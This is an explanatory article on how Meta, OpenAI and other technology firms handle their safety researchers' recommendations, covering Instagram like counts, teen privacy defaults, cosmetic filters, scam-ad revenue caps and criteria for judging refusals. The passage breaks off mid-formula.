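# How technology companies respond to their own safety researchers' recommendations

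## How safety recommendations are made and decided inside technology firms

Large technology companies employ safety researchers to find out what harm their products may do. Their studies, tests and reviews often lead to a recommendation, which is a specific change they propose to someone with the power to make it. The change may be as small as hiding the like counts on Instagram or as large as holding back an AI model. Most recommendations, and most responses to them, are never made public. Those that have become public have started a long argument about whether companies take their researchers' advice seriously.

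Several occupations do this work. User researchers survey and interview people about what happens to them on a product. Integrity teams, as Facebook calls them, are data scientists and engineers who try to reduce misinformation, harassment and other abuse. Red teams attack a product before hostile outsiders can, and alignment researchers at AI developers test whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Many of these people count as "trust and safety" staff. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) cites the profession's own association as estimating that it has over 100,000 members worldwide. Few of them run products. On the largest platforms, according to *Accountability Infrastructure* (2023), product leaders bring in the revenue, while legal and policy teams, including most trust-and-safety workers, act as a counterweight.

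### One recommendation from finding to public statement

The best-documented example comes from Facebook. In their Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reconstructed it from leaked company documents.

In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, a score that gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment. That summer its data scientists repeatedly surveyed users, many of whom felt that their feeds had got worse. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes another, ongoing Facebook survey called TRIPS, which asked people whether they had encountered problems such as bullying or misinformation in the past seven days. In April 2019 two researchers passed on a complaint from Poland,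 where one political party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. In other memos, staff traced much of the trouble to reshared posts.

In response to that finding, one data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Colleagues later chose a narrower target, "downstream MSI", the part of the formula that ranked a post higher if people further down the chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests on civic and health content, weakening this term reduced the spread of false material, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020.

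Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Mark Zuckerberg to extend it. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote to colleagues in April 2020. She added that he was open to testing, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive topics the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits. The public learned of the earlier refusal from the leak a month later.

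It would be easy to read this as safety staff on one side and management on the other, but the staff themselves disagreed. In December 2020 a departing employee criticised "de-amplification", a closely related measure, in posts that leaked alongside Facebook's *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a memo by the same person that is otherwise highly critical of the company. The employee wrote the value of a post roughly as

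$$V = \gamma_1(\text{upstream} + \gamma_2\,\text{downstream}),$$

where the downstream term stands for engagement further along the chain. Ordinary penalties for bad content lower $\gamma_1$, and de-amplification lowers $\gamma_2$. If the company's real goal is engagement minus some multiple of the amount of bad content, the argument went, then a fixed penalty on everything downstream is a blunt tool: for the same engagement, users end up seeing more bad content than they would if the penalty fell on bad posts directly. The employee also believed that Facebook still counted downstream engagement in full when it judged experiments. Engineers could then win approval for changes that brought the suppressed material back by another route. So a refusal can have respectable technical grounds, and an accepted recommendation can fail because the company went on rewarding the old behaviour.

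### The cost test and the launch review

Zuckerberg's condition about MSI is an informal version of what engineers call a guardrail metric, a measure such as time spent or revenue that a proposed change may not push below a set limit. Companies use formal guardrails in A/B tests, where they show a change to a random group of users and compare them with the rest. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) sets out the rule behind Spotify's "shipping recommendations". In its example, a team wants to increase the minutes of music people play, which is the success metric. Podcast minutes are the guardrail, so that music does not just replace podcast listening. The team also checks whether the share of users whose app crashes has risen.

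The burden of proof is on the change being tested. Call its true effect on the guardrail $\delta$ and the tolerated loss $m$. The test starts from the assumption that $\delta \leq -m$, meaning that the damage is at least as large as the limit, and the change passes only if the data rule this out. A change therefore fails if the experiment is too small to settle the matter. It must also pass every guardrail, while improving one success metric is enough. If a change has no effect on five guardrails, and each test independently has an 80% chance of clearing it, it passes all five only about 33% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by designing experiments with more statistical power. A company that skips the correction will reject harmless changes by chance, including safety changes.

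The same procedure could protect safety if, for example, a company made reports of bullying a guardrail and let them block a feature that raises time spent. But when engagement is a guardrail and the harm appears nowhere in the rule, no reduction in harm, however large, can make up for a loss of engagement. Firms also differ in what they do after a change breaches a guardrail. *AgentX* (2026), which describes automated experiments on recommender systems, gives a tiered design in which a severe fall in a core metric blocks the change, while a moderate one escalates it for a further decision. The quoted version of Zuckerberg's condition puts no number on "material", which left the limit to his judgement.

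A change that passes its test usually goes to a launch review, the internal check that a product or model must pass before release. At Facebook in 2020, significant launches in News Feed and in recommendations went through a review that included Public Policy, the department that deals with governments. According to the departing employee's memo, decision-makers vetoed a July 2020 change to group recommendations because it might upset political figures during the US election. The company usually explained that Public Policy was included because it supplied local context and knowledge of regulatory risk. Colleagues who replied to the memo were divided. One thought Facebook already removed too much speech, and another, who found the memo largely right, worried that following it "could hasten our own demise".

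### What can become of a recommendation

A recommendation's disposition is whether the company accepted it, accepted it in part, deferred it, declined it or left it unanswered. A single label can mislead because a company may treat parts of a recommendation differently, as when Facebook accepted the downstream MSI change for civic and health content but declined to extend it.

Companies rarely publish what they decided about each recommendation, but OpenAI did for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, it asked outside reviewers to criticise its tests of whether someone could retrain the model for dangerous uses. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations and reports that OpenAI said it had incorporated nine. METR itself counted eight: five of seven on drawing out the model's full abilities, two of six on further evaluations,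 and one of three requests for information. The one mitigation METR proposed was not among them.

OpenAI published its answers to all the reviewers in an appendix to the model card, the document that accompanies a release. The appendix lists ten items as implemented and three as not adopted, with a reason for each refusal. One of the ten clarifies the criteria OpenAI uses to class a model as highly capable, but METR marked its own request on this point as only partially addressed because OpenAI had not published the thresholds. Another item is listed as implemented even though OpenAI left future cost estimates for follow-up. OpenAI and METR disagreed about what "implemented" meant, although they were on reasonable terms and working from the same list.

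Recommendations that get no answer are harder to document than those that are refused. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes product teams that treated ethics concerns as "somebody else's problem". A proposal can lapse this way without anyone refusing it.

People who want safety advice to be "binding" may mean that the company must answer with its decision and reasons, that it must act, usually by a deadline, or that it may not proceed with a launch until it has acted. A duty to answer leaves the company free to refuse. A duty to act within a year lets a harmful feature run for most of that year. A hold on the launch puts no pressure on a company that is content to wait or whose product is already on sale.

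*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) surveyed auditors of AI systems, some working inside the companies they audited and others from outside. 28 of 43 auditors reported an unmet need for a commitment to fix problems within a set time, and 23 of 43 reported an unmet need for the power to require specific changes before deployment.

### How outsiders find out

The public learns about these decisions mainly from leaks, lawsuits, testimony, official investigations and the companies' own accounts, each of which has its own slant.

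Leakers copy documents that alarm them from among those they can access, so leaks overrepresent disputes relative to routine approvals. In court discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents, which can go far beyond what one employee could access, but the claims in the suit determine the search, and lawyers then present the passages that help their client. Witnesses can add what nobody wrote down, though they often have a reputation or a legal position to protect. Official investigators can often compel evidence, but they tend to arrive after something has gone badly wrong, so they find the warnings that came true. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) concludes from disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that people knew of the hazards beforehand and that their organisations did not act. Evidence from disasters cannot show how often an organisation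 ignored a similar warning and nothing happened.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that industry scientists generally work under confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish. They know of no published Facebook research on interventions that failed. METR, an outside evaluator, also had to submit its post about gpt-oss to OpenAI for approval. It removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change.

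A deeper problem is that outsiders see some of the refusals but do not know how many recommendations were made. Suppose two companies each receive 1,000 recommendations. The first refuses 200, and an employee angry about refusals leaks one in five of them (40 documents) and one in 80 of the 800 acceptances (ten documents). The second refuses 800, and an employee leaks one document in 20 regardless of outcome, which also produces 40 refusals and ten acceptances. In both leaks, 80% of the documents record a refusal, though the true rate is 20% at the first company and 80% at the second. In general, the odds of refusal in a leak equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the share of refusals leaked to the share of acceptances leaked, and outsiders hardly ever know that ratio.

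Cases that haven't leaked could involve bad conduct as easily as good. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the leaks so far probably reflect a much larger body of suppressed research, and they cite Meta employees who allege that lawyers advised them not to gather some sensitive data on children. A leaked document is good evidence of the decision it records and the reasons people gave at the time, but it can't show how often firms make such decisions.

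Surveys do not show what share of recommendations companies adopt, either. Four in five auditors in *Who Audits the Auditors?* had recommended changes that were never implemented. That figure counts auditors, not recommendations, though people sometimes repeat it as if companies rejected 80% of recommendations. An auditor who made 50 proposals and saw one go unimplemented counts the same as an auditor who saw all 50 go unimplemented. An adoption rate can be calculated for METR's 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had limited the review in advance to suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, which presumably raised the share that it adopted.

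### Three readings of the record

One interpretation is that companies put growth first. Hagey and Horwitz write that Facebook often lacked "the will or the ability" to address flaws it knew about, and Zuckerberg's answer on downstream MSI fits that description. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare technology firms to tobacco and oil companies, which had financial reasons to bury their scientists' findings.

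The companies themselves tend to describe ordinary trade-offs. Any ranking system will promote some objectionable content, Backstrom told the Journal, and Facebook has an integrity team to track such problems and reduce them. There is real evidence for this view too, including the civic and health change and the items that OpenAI adopted. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that since 2023 companies have created more dedicated roles, and that leading firms have begun to check AI tools against risk thresholds before deployment. (Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft.)

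The remaining explanation is that the problem lies in who holds authority and how companies reward staff. A product manager with a launch date and a quarterly target can turn down a proposal that threatens both without being callous. Interviews with safety and ethics staff strongly support this explanation. In more than 120 of the 161 studies, Deng and colleagues found reports that companies gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development, and many studies described leaders pushing back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) had already found misaligned incentives and decision-making that reacted only to outside pressure.

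Ali and colleagues give the closest view of how this works. Their 25 interviewees described most product teams as friendly. But safety staff often came in after a model had been trained, when any serious change would cause a delay, and they had no authority to insist on one. They relied on relationships instead, and reorganisations broke these up; one intern had three bosses in three months. The same intern's team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. Speaking up was also a personal risk. Ali and colleagues reject "ethics washing" as too simple an explanation, since some interventions did go through, depending on who happened to be present.

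The participants in these studies are mostly people who make recommendations. Only four of Ali and colleagues' interviews were with machine-learning staff outside responsible AI, and many of the people they approached declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) covered 26 AI ethics professionals at eight US companies and deliberately left out legal and policy teams. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) is useful because it studied product managers, who also described diffused responsibility and missing incentives. At companies with responsible-AI principles, the odds that a manager took a given protective step were between 1.8 and 7.1 times as high as at companies without them, depending on the step. This is a correlation, and companies that write principles may differ in other ways, but it is roughly what one would expect if the rules a manager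 works under matter as much as the manager's own views.

The explanation based on authority and incentives works best for the many decisions that middle managers make under targets set by others. It explains less well what happened in April 2020, when the proposal reached the one person at Facebook who could have changed the targets.

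## Meta's decisions on safety changes that cost growth or revenue

The April 2020 decision on downstream MSI was one of several that went to the top executives of Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. The best documented of the others concern Instagram, Meta's photo and video app. Between 2019 and 2021, its staff proposed hiding like counts, banning filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, making teenagers' accounts private by default and hiring more people to work on well-being. A consultant also sent executives a survey of users' bad experiences. Meta later did some of what they asked.

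Much of the detail comes from *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by American school districts that are suing Meta and other social media companies. Their lawyers wrote it to stop a judge from ending the case before trial. At that stage a judge must draw all reasonable inferences in favour of the side that wants a trial, so the lawyers had to show only that a jury could believe their account. They quote internal messages and sworn testimony, often a few words at a time, and connect the quotations with their own argument. The quotations are good evidence of what employees wrote, but the claim that Meta "chose profits over safety" is the lawyers' conclusion. Duffy's CNN report, *Lawsuit alleges social media giants buried their own research* (2025), treated the brief's claims as allegations.

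Meta objects to being judged on excerpts from its documents. It answered a similar complaint from New Mexico by accusing the state of "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents", as Ortutay reported in *Meta's 'historical reluctance' to protect children on Instagram laid bare* (2024). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told a court in Oakland in August 2026 that reporters and lawyers were "taking small bits from much larger documents", according to Michigan Public (2026). In some of the cases below, this objection significantly affects what a reader can conclude.

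### Hiding like counts

Instagram shows how many people have liked each post. Its researchers found that these counts led people, especially teenagers, to compare themselves unfavourably with others. One document describes the researchers as "pretty confident of a causal link". They also associated such comparison with loneliness, worse body image and low mood. In 2019 Mosseri announced that Instagram would test hiding the counts, an initiative known internally as Project Daisy.

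Staff tested two versions. "Pure Daisy" hid like counts on everyone's posts except the user's own, while "Popular Daisy" left them visible on accounts with very large followings. Both reduced negative comparison, and Pure Daisy reduced it more. The results that lawyers have quoted concern how often people compared likes and whether they felt worse about themselves, rather than depression or self-harm. But both versions were tested on the live product, and one employee called Daisy a "rare case" in which a product change could improve well-being for almost everyone.

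Measurements showed that Daisy reduced advertising revenue by 1% and time spent in the app by 0.29%. The lost time is only about five seconds a day for someone who uses the app for half an hour, but the lost revenue is harder to dismiss. Zuckerberg reviewed the project in February 2020, and a later internal message warned that Instagram would need "stronger evidence" than it had brought to that review. He had written that there was "something nice" about not quantifying likes, but that he was "unconvinced" that a complete rollout "would be positive". The districts' lawyers cut some words from the middle of that sentence, so it is unclear whether he meant positive for users or for the business. Another internal message described Daisy as "pretty negative to FB metrics", which is clearer evidence that its effect on metrics counted against it.

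Researchers recommended launching Daisy again in October 2020. In 2021 Meta released it as a setting that users had to find and switch on, and 0.72% of them did. The company had nominally accepted part of the recommendation. Leaving the choice to users respects people who like seeing the counts, and the research showed that hiding them reduced comparison, not that most people wanted them hidden. But the researchers had proposed changing what everyone saw, and nothing changed for more than 99% of users. Members of the safety teams complained that the company had set the bar for well-being improvements "too high to be achievable". The lawyers also quote someone on the growth team, whose job was to increase the number of users, as writing "It's a social comparison app", but there is no sign that this person had any say in the decision.

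### Banning cosmetic-surgery filters

Some Instagram filters reshape a user's nose or jaw in ways that make-up cannot. In October 2019 Meta banned them temporarily and consulted 18 outside experts, a large majority of whom recommended prohibiting them. Margaret Stewart, a senior employee, asked Mosseri and others to support a ban. She conceded that nobody could expect much academic research on such a new technology, but wrote that the experts were "nearly unanimous on the harm here". Other staff noted that teenage girls were by far the heaviest users.

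The emails that followed became public when Mosseri testified in Los Angeles in February 2026. The Tech Oversight Project's *Adam Mosseri Haunted by Past Social Media Addiction Comments, Meta Document Deletion* (2026), a campaign group's hostile summary, quotes them from the court transcript. Jon Hegeman, a Meta executive, argued that a blanket ban would "limit our ability to be competitive in Asian markets, including India". Mosseri replied that he agreed but would "probably frame things differently", because Hegeman's framing was not persuading Stewart and her colleagues. The campaigners read this as an attempt to disguise a commercial motive, but Mosseri may have seen better reasons for the same conclusion.

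A memo then gave Meta's leaders two options. The first was to keep the ban, which would reduce the well-being concerns and avoid trouble with the press and regulators but limit growth. The second was to lift the ban and stop recommending the filters, which would limit growth less but leave a "still notable well-being risk". Nick Clegg, who ran global affairs, warned that people would "rightly" accuse Meta of putting growth over responsibility. Mosseri and Zuckerberg chose the second option. Users could make and share the filters, but Instagram would not promote them in its effects gallery. The Tech Oversight Project says the ban lasted about two months, whereas the districts' lawyers say it ended in May 2020, seven months after it began.

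Stewart wrote to Zuckerberg that she respected his decision but thought it was wrong. One of her two teenage daughters had been in hospital twice, partly for body dysmorphia, an obsessive preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. She admitted this made her somewhat biased. She also predicted that hard proof of causal harm would take many years, if it ever came.

Neither side of this dispute had much data. Stewart relied on expert opinion, and the case for lifting the ban relied on a similar judgement, that "any restriction is likely to reduce engagement if people go elsewhere". The quoted documents don't estimate how many people would leave. This unquantified worry about competition was enough here, which is striking because Daisy's supporters had run experiments and were still told they needed stronger evidence. The decision is easier to defend on grounds of free expression.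 A filter alters a user's own picture at that user's request, adults use filters too, and a company that bans one effect because it may encourage an unhealthy ideal will have trouble saying which others it would ban. That argument is weaker for 13-year-olds, and Stewart had asked only for a "moderately protective stance" because of the risk to minors. The memo's two options did not include a ban for minors alone, at least as the campaigners quote it.

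### Making teen accounts private by default

In autumn 2019 a Meta researcher held hour-long interviews with users in Los Angeles. Almost all of them thought that younger and new users should start with a private Instagram account, whose posts only approved followers can see. Sexual messages from strangers had particularly upset them. A 14-year-old said that at age 11 they had given an address to an account offering a gift card, and that they were then threatened with stalking. The researcher recommended that Meta make all teen accounts private by default and allow only people connected to a teenager to tag or mention them or add them to group messages.

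Meta asked its growth team how stricter default settings for teenagers would affect the number of users. One member expected them to "smash engagement". By spring 2020 the team had estimated a loss of 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year, and in April leaders told the researchers that Meta would not create any new defaults of this kind. The researchers were also asked for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made". They published an internal note arguing for the existing defaults, saying that stricter ones would make it harder for new users to form "positive connections with people they don't know". Privately, according to the districts' lawyers, they thought Meta should "man up and default people".

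The note's argument has some merit, since many people use Instagram to find strangers who share an interest. But the note is almost worthless as evidence of what the safety staff advised, because anyone who read it without the private messages would conclude that Meta's own researchers had opposed the change.

Meta considered the proposal again in August 2020. Five teams (policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being) recommended "Launch Now". The growth team alone recommended holding off, because it forecast that Instagram would have 2.2% fewer daily teenage users after five years. Meta did not launch because, according to a later message, "the growth impact was too high". The districts' brief attributes the decision to Meta's leadership but does not name who made it.

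A Meta presentation estimated that the default would prevent 5.4 million unwanted direct-message interactions a day. The lawyers multiply this by 365 and allege that a year's delay allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions between adults and minors. (The product is closer to two billion.) The daily figure is Meta's own estimate, but the annual one assumes that the rate stayed constant and that the default would have taken full effect on the first day. The lawyers also describe the 5.4 million as "unwanted interactions" in one place and as contact between adults and minors in another, which may not be the same thing. If both of Meta's internal estimates were right, the default would have prevented roughly 1,300 unwanted interactions in its first year for every teenage user that Instagram lost.

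Meta adopted the idea in stages. In March 2021 it announced that adults could no longer message teenagers who did not follow them. That year it also began to show new users under 16 a sign-up screen with the private option already selected. The screen did not cover teenagers who already had accounts or new users aged 16 and 17, and Instagram's former head of safety and well-being testified that the preselected option was not a true default. An employee complained in a message that the change was "about looking good to regulators" and had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". The lawyers use the message to show a cynical motive, but the second half of it helps Meta. If the employee was right, the change lost Meta users and produced little safety benefit that the company could measure. The metrics may also have measured the wrong thing.

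Late in 2024, about five years after the interviews in Los Angeles, Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which applied private settings to new and existing teenage users and let them receive messages only from people they followed or were already connected to. Meta thus accepted the proposal, after in effect deferring it for most of those five years. It has since limited teenagers by default to content like that of an age-appropriate film, and under-18s need a parent's permission to turn this setting off. Meta cites a survey it commissioned from Ipsos in which 94% of American parents called Teen Accounts helpful.

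Mosseri has defended a more selective approach. New Mexico's lawyers asked him in a deposition why Instagram had gone on recommending teenagers' accounts to adults despite concerns about sexual exploitation. Lee (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg, Adam Mosseri's words used against them in never-before-seen videos* that he said Meta believed in "proportional risk mitigation" and had tried to identify the adults most likely to be a problem and remove only them from the recommendations. This is sensible if Meta can tell which adults are dangerous, but a 2023 internal document that the districts' lawyers cite suggests that it often could not, or not soon enough. According to the document, the feature had in three months recommended nearly two million minors to adults suspected of grooming.

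### The 2021 request for well-being staff

Meta also declined to fund an August 2021 request from Instagram's well-being team for more people to work on compulsive use, bullying, users' connections with others, and suicide and self-injury, according to emails that state lawyers have quoted in court filings. Clegg took the request to Zuckerberg, writing that the work was "under-staffed and fragmented" and that a lack of investment in product development was holding the company back.

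The lawyers allege that Zuckerberg did not reply for months. In October, Mosseri told Emily Dalton Smith, a vice president of product, that he was "really worried about this" and that they had talked about it for a long time with little progress. She agreed. She thought Meta had learned a lot from its research on well-being but had done badly at applying the findings to its products, and there was no new money for this in 2022. Clegg tried again in November with a smaller request, and Susan Li, a senior finance executive, answered that staffing was too constrained. Li had also relayed the leadership's refusal of an April 2019 proposal to fund engineers to work on compulsive use.

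Meta first left this recommendation unanswered, then rejected it on budget grounds. The cost was in salaries, and the quoted emails contain no estimate of lost users or engagement. Companies often refuse requests for staff, and the filings do not show what Meta was already spending on safety or which other teams Li turned down that autumn. Meta told Ortutay in 2024 that it had spent a decade on these issues and hired people who had devoted their careers to them. The refusal is still hard to dismiss as routine because the request came from Clegg and Mosseri, two of the most senior people in the company. Mosseri had also sided with growth on the filters.

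Members of the U.S. Senate (2023) later asked Meta for its internal communications about such requests, which the attorney general of Massachusetts had described in a complaint. They also asked for every reply to an email that reached Zuckerberg while Clegg was waiting for an answer.

### Arturo Béjar's survey and email

Arturo Béjar led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015. According to *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he came back as a consultant to Instagram in 2019 because his teenage daughter and her friends kept receiving sexual advances and abuse there. He found that the company had dropped most of the tools his old group had built. One was a set of questions, in teenagers' own language, about what was wrong and how bad it felt. The share of 13- and 14-year-olds who finished the questions rose from 11% to 82% while his group worked on the tool.

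He wrote to Zuckerberg, Mosseri, chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and chief product officer Chris Cox on 5 October 2021, the day Frances Haugen, who had leaked thousands of Facebook documents, testified to Congress (Ortutay, 2023). His email drew on a survey called BEEF, which asked users what had happened to them on Instagram in the previous seven days. The Record reports that the survey covered 238,000 users, while The Tech Oversight Project puts the number at about 269,000.

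The main finding was a gap between what people experienced and what Meta's systems recorded. In any week, 51% of users had a bad experience. Of those, 1% reported it, and 2% of the reports got the content taken down, so two in every 10,000 people with a bad experience got the result they wanted. Meta's preferred public measure was prevalence, which is based on content that breaks its rules. Béjar's earlier work had found that well over 90% of what people reported did not break any rule, so both measures could be accurate and still differ enormously. For example, a 14-year-old might get three messages from strangers in one day asking for a date, and the rules may allow each of them.

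The figures for users aged 13 to 15 caused most of the later outcry. According to the email, 21.8% had been bullied in the past week, 39.4% had compared themselves negatively with others and 24.4% had received unwanted advances. Meta's research team later revised the last figure to 13%. The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*, a report on the Oakland trial, gives 21% for negative comparison, also about half the number in the email. An executive would therefore have had good reason to want the data checked before acting on them. But even the revised figure for unwanted advances, which comes from Meta's own researchers, is about one in eight of these users in a week.

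Béjar told the Senate that Meta should regularly survey teenagers about what they experienced, publish the results and set goals for improving them. He also wanted a simple button for flagging unwanted contact, with a choice of reasons such as "it's gross". He did not expect these changes to affect revenue much. In this they differ from the other changes to Instagram, and lost engagement cannot easily explain why Meta did not act on them. Sandberg replied with sympathy for his daughter but no plan. Mosseri asked for a meeting. Zuckerberg never answered, which Béjar could not remember happening before. In September 2023, Béjar still could not find a way for a minor to flag an Instagram conversation as containing unwanted sexual advances.

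Accounts also differ on what Meta did with the survey. In messages read out in Los Angeles, a researcher wrote that there had been an instruction, "for policy/legal reasons", to delete the answers about how bad an experience had made people feel. Mosseri testified that the researcher was mistaken and that Meta still had BEEF data. Meta could have deleted those answers and kept the rest of the survey. Mosseri also acknowledged that he had never read the survey in full.

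Meta denies ignoring such problems. In Duffy's *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were 'addictive,' documents show*, spokesperson Liza Crenshaw says that the company's researchers continued to study negative experiences to improve the apps, and that their work informed parental controls and default settings for teenagers. In Oakland, Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt conceded that some users struggle, but argued that research shows no clear link between adolescents' use of social media and lower well-being. The states had stressed a survey finding that one in five teenagers felt worse after using the apps, and Schmidt pointed to the 41% in the same document who felt positively. That is a fair correction to any claim that Instagram makes most teenagers unhappy, but it does not address Béjar's point, which was about the minority who had been harassed.

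### What executives and former staff said in court

The trials of 2026 put several of these people under oath. Los Angeles came first, in a case brought by a young woman who said that she had become addicted to social media as a child, followed by New Mexico and then Oakland, where four of the 29 states that had sued Meta in 2023 went to trial. (Meta lost the first two.)

Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles on 18 February, rejecting the charge that Meta designs its products to keep people scrolling and saying the company focused on maximising "value" to users. In Oakland, the states later produced a 2016 email that described the "overall company goal" for Instagram as "teen time spent", as Ruwitch reported in *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026). An email from 2016 does not establish what the goal was in 2020. But people use products that they value, and as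 long as Meta measures value by use, maximising value and maximising use will look the same to people inside the company. The two aims diverged with Daisy, when people felt better but used the app slightly less.

Mosseri said in the New Mexico deposition that "we will prioritize safety over profits". He would not promise to do everything possible to keep teenagers safe, saying that on a platform with two billion users, some will always see something harmful. In Oakland he denied hiding information from the public. "I am not trying to encourage my team to hide anything," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post.

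Much of his questioning there concerned Take a Break, a reminder to stop scrolling that Instagram introduced in 2021 as an optional setting. George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on the well-being team, testified that his colleagues had wanted it on by default for younger teenagers. They did not get approval because, he said, "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). According to internal documents quoted by the districts' lawyers, leaders also regarded such a default as a "one-way door", because switching off a safety feature after launch "looks really bad", so the team could not even test it. This public-relations concern is understandable, but it makes features harder to try out the more obviously protective they are. Without a trial, the team could not produce the evidence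 of benefit that might have justified the tradeoff.

Mosseri was visibly frustrated at this focus on one tool. He said Instagram had launched many safety features and tried to improve them over time. Take a Break is now on by default for teenagers as part of Teen Accounts. Meta told Ruwitch that it stood by its record, which includes stronger privacy settings and a reminder to close Instagram after an hour.

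Béjar told the Oakland jury that the company's incentives explained the pattern. He said that performance reviews and pay for people who worked on user-facing products depended mostly on how many people used the products and for how long, and that "in that context, safety was an afterthought" (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). Yet he also called Meta "incredible at taking a metric and reducing it". He had written to Zuckerberg because he thought only Zuckerberg could change how the company dealt with harm.

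Meta used safety as a guardrail metric in at least one place. A technical document that the districts' lawyers cite limited how much a change to Instagram's ranking algorithm could worsen a safety measure. The limit was 0.1% for users in general and 0.24% for teenagers, so it allowed more than twice as much deterioration for the group at greater risk. An expert witness for Meta agreed that it was "intuitively plausible" that this protected teenagers less than it should. The reason for the difference may be statistical, because estimates for a smaller group are noisier and a tight limit would block more harmless changes by chance. But the usual way to deal with noise is to run a larger or longer experiment, and a looser limit raises the risk of approving changes that harm teenagers.

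### The revenue limit on action against scam advertisers

In the Instagram cases, executives weighed a particular change against its cost. With fraudulent advertising, Meta is accused of having fixed the acceptable cost beforehand. Reuters reported on the arrangement in November 2025. The following month the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, and the Department of Licensing and Consumer Affairs' *Complaint* (2025) describes a limit of 0.15% of revenue on what the company could lose through action against suspect advertisers. Meta took in about $90 billion in the first half of 2025, so the limit came to

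$$0.0015 \times \$90\text{ billion} = \$135\text{ million}$$

for those six months.

These are a plaintiff's allegations. The 0.15% may have been a limit on what staff's actions against scams could cost the company, or a forecast of what their existing plans would cost. A forecast would be unremarkable, but a limit would require staff who reached it to leave known scams running.

Suppose a team has identified advertisers who are certainly fraudulent and who spend $300 million in half a year. Under a ceiling of $135 million, it can remove advertisers who account for 45% of that spending. If the scammers double their spending, the share falls to 22.5%, so the team may stop a smaller part of the fraud as the fraud becomes more successful. The ceiling is cruder than the test Zuckerberg applied to downstream MSI, where a large enough benefit might in theory have changed his mind.

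The cap is separate from another choice that every advertising company has to make, which is how sure it must be before it bans someone. Let $p$ be the estimated probability that an advertiser is a fraud, $W$ the harm of banning an honest one and $F$ the harm of leaving a fraudulent one in place. A ban does more good than harm when $pF > (1-p)W$, so the company should act once $p$ passes a threshold $t$ for which

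$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{W}{F}.$$

A company that bans advertisers only when it is 90% sure they are scammers treats a wrongful ban as nine times as bad as a missed scammer. That may be defensible where a ban would ruin a small business and the suspected offence is minor, but it is much harder to defend where an advertisement could cost a pensioner their life savings. When a company is not sure enough to ban an advertiser, it can still ask for proof of identity or hold back the advertisement while someone checks it.

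A high threshold at least has a purpose apart from revenue, because it protects honest advertisers from mistakes. A cap on lost revenue treats money from honest and fraudulent advertisers the same. If Meta was concerned about wrongful bans, it could have capped their number instead, and its staff could then have removed any amount of advertising they were sure was fraudulent.

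## Telling a justified refusal from an unjustified one

A fixed cap on lost revenue is fairly easy to criticise because it blocks good safety measures along with bad ones. Most refusals are harder to judge. Researchers are sometimes wrong, and a company should turn down a proposal that rests on weak evidence or would not work. But a company that just dislikes the cost can give the same explanation. Four questions help to tell the two kinds of refusal apart: whether anyone recorded the objection at the time, whether it rests on evidence, whether a better study or another remedy followed, and whether the person who decided had a stake in the affected metric.

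### How to judge a refusal

An objection recorded at the time of the decision deserves more weight than one a company first raises after being sued, when it has had time to choose its best argument. The documents should also show what decided the matter, which Meta's note on privacy defaults for teenagers, written after the decision, does not. A missing record is weaker evidence, because executives settle many things in conversation and outsiders see only some of the paperwork.

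A company's objection that a study may be biased is stronger if the company specifies which way the bias runs, how large it might be and how to check. The company should also be willing to raise the same objection against results it likes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta once used a lenient threshold of p < 0.1 in published research on benefits to users' well-being. (The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this strong if there is no real effect.) Meta's joint studies with academics on possible harms to the 2020 election were stricter, because they corrected for the number of outcomes tested. In one of them, leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%. The correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the result did not count as significant. Either standard is defensible, but a company that applies the stricter one only to harms will tend to find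 fewer harms.

Weak evidence is usually a better reason for another study than for dropping the subject. Suppose a change has a probability $p$ of working, brings a benefit $B$ if it works, and costs $C$ either way. On present evidence the company should decline if $pB < C$. But a study that settled the question would let it adopt the change only if the change works, and that is worth

$$p(B - C).$$

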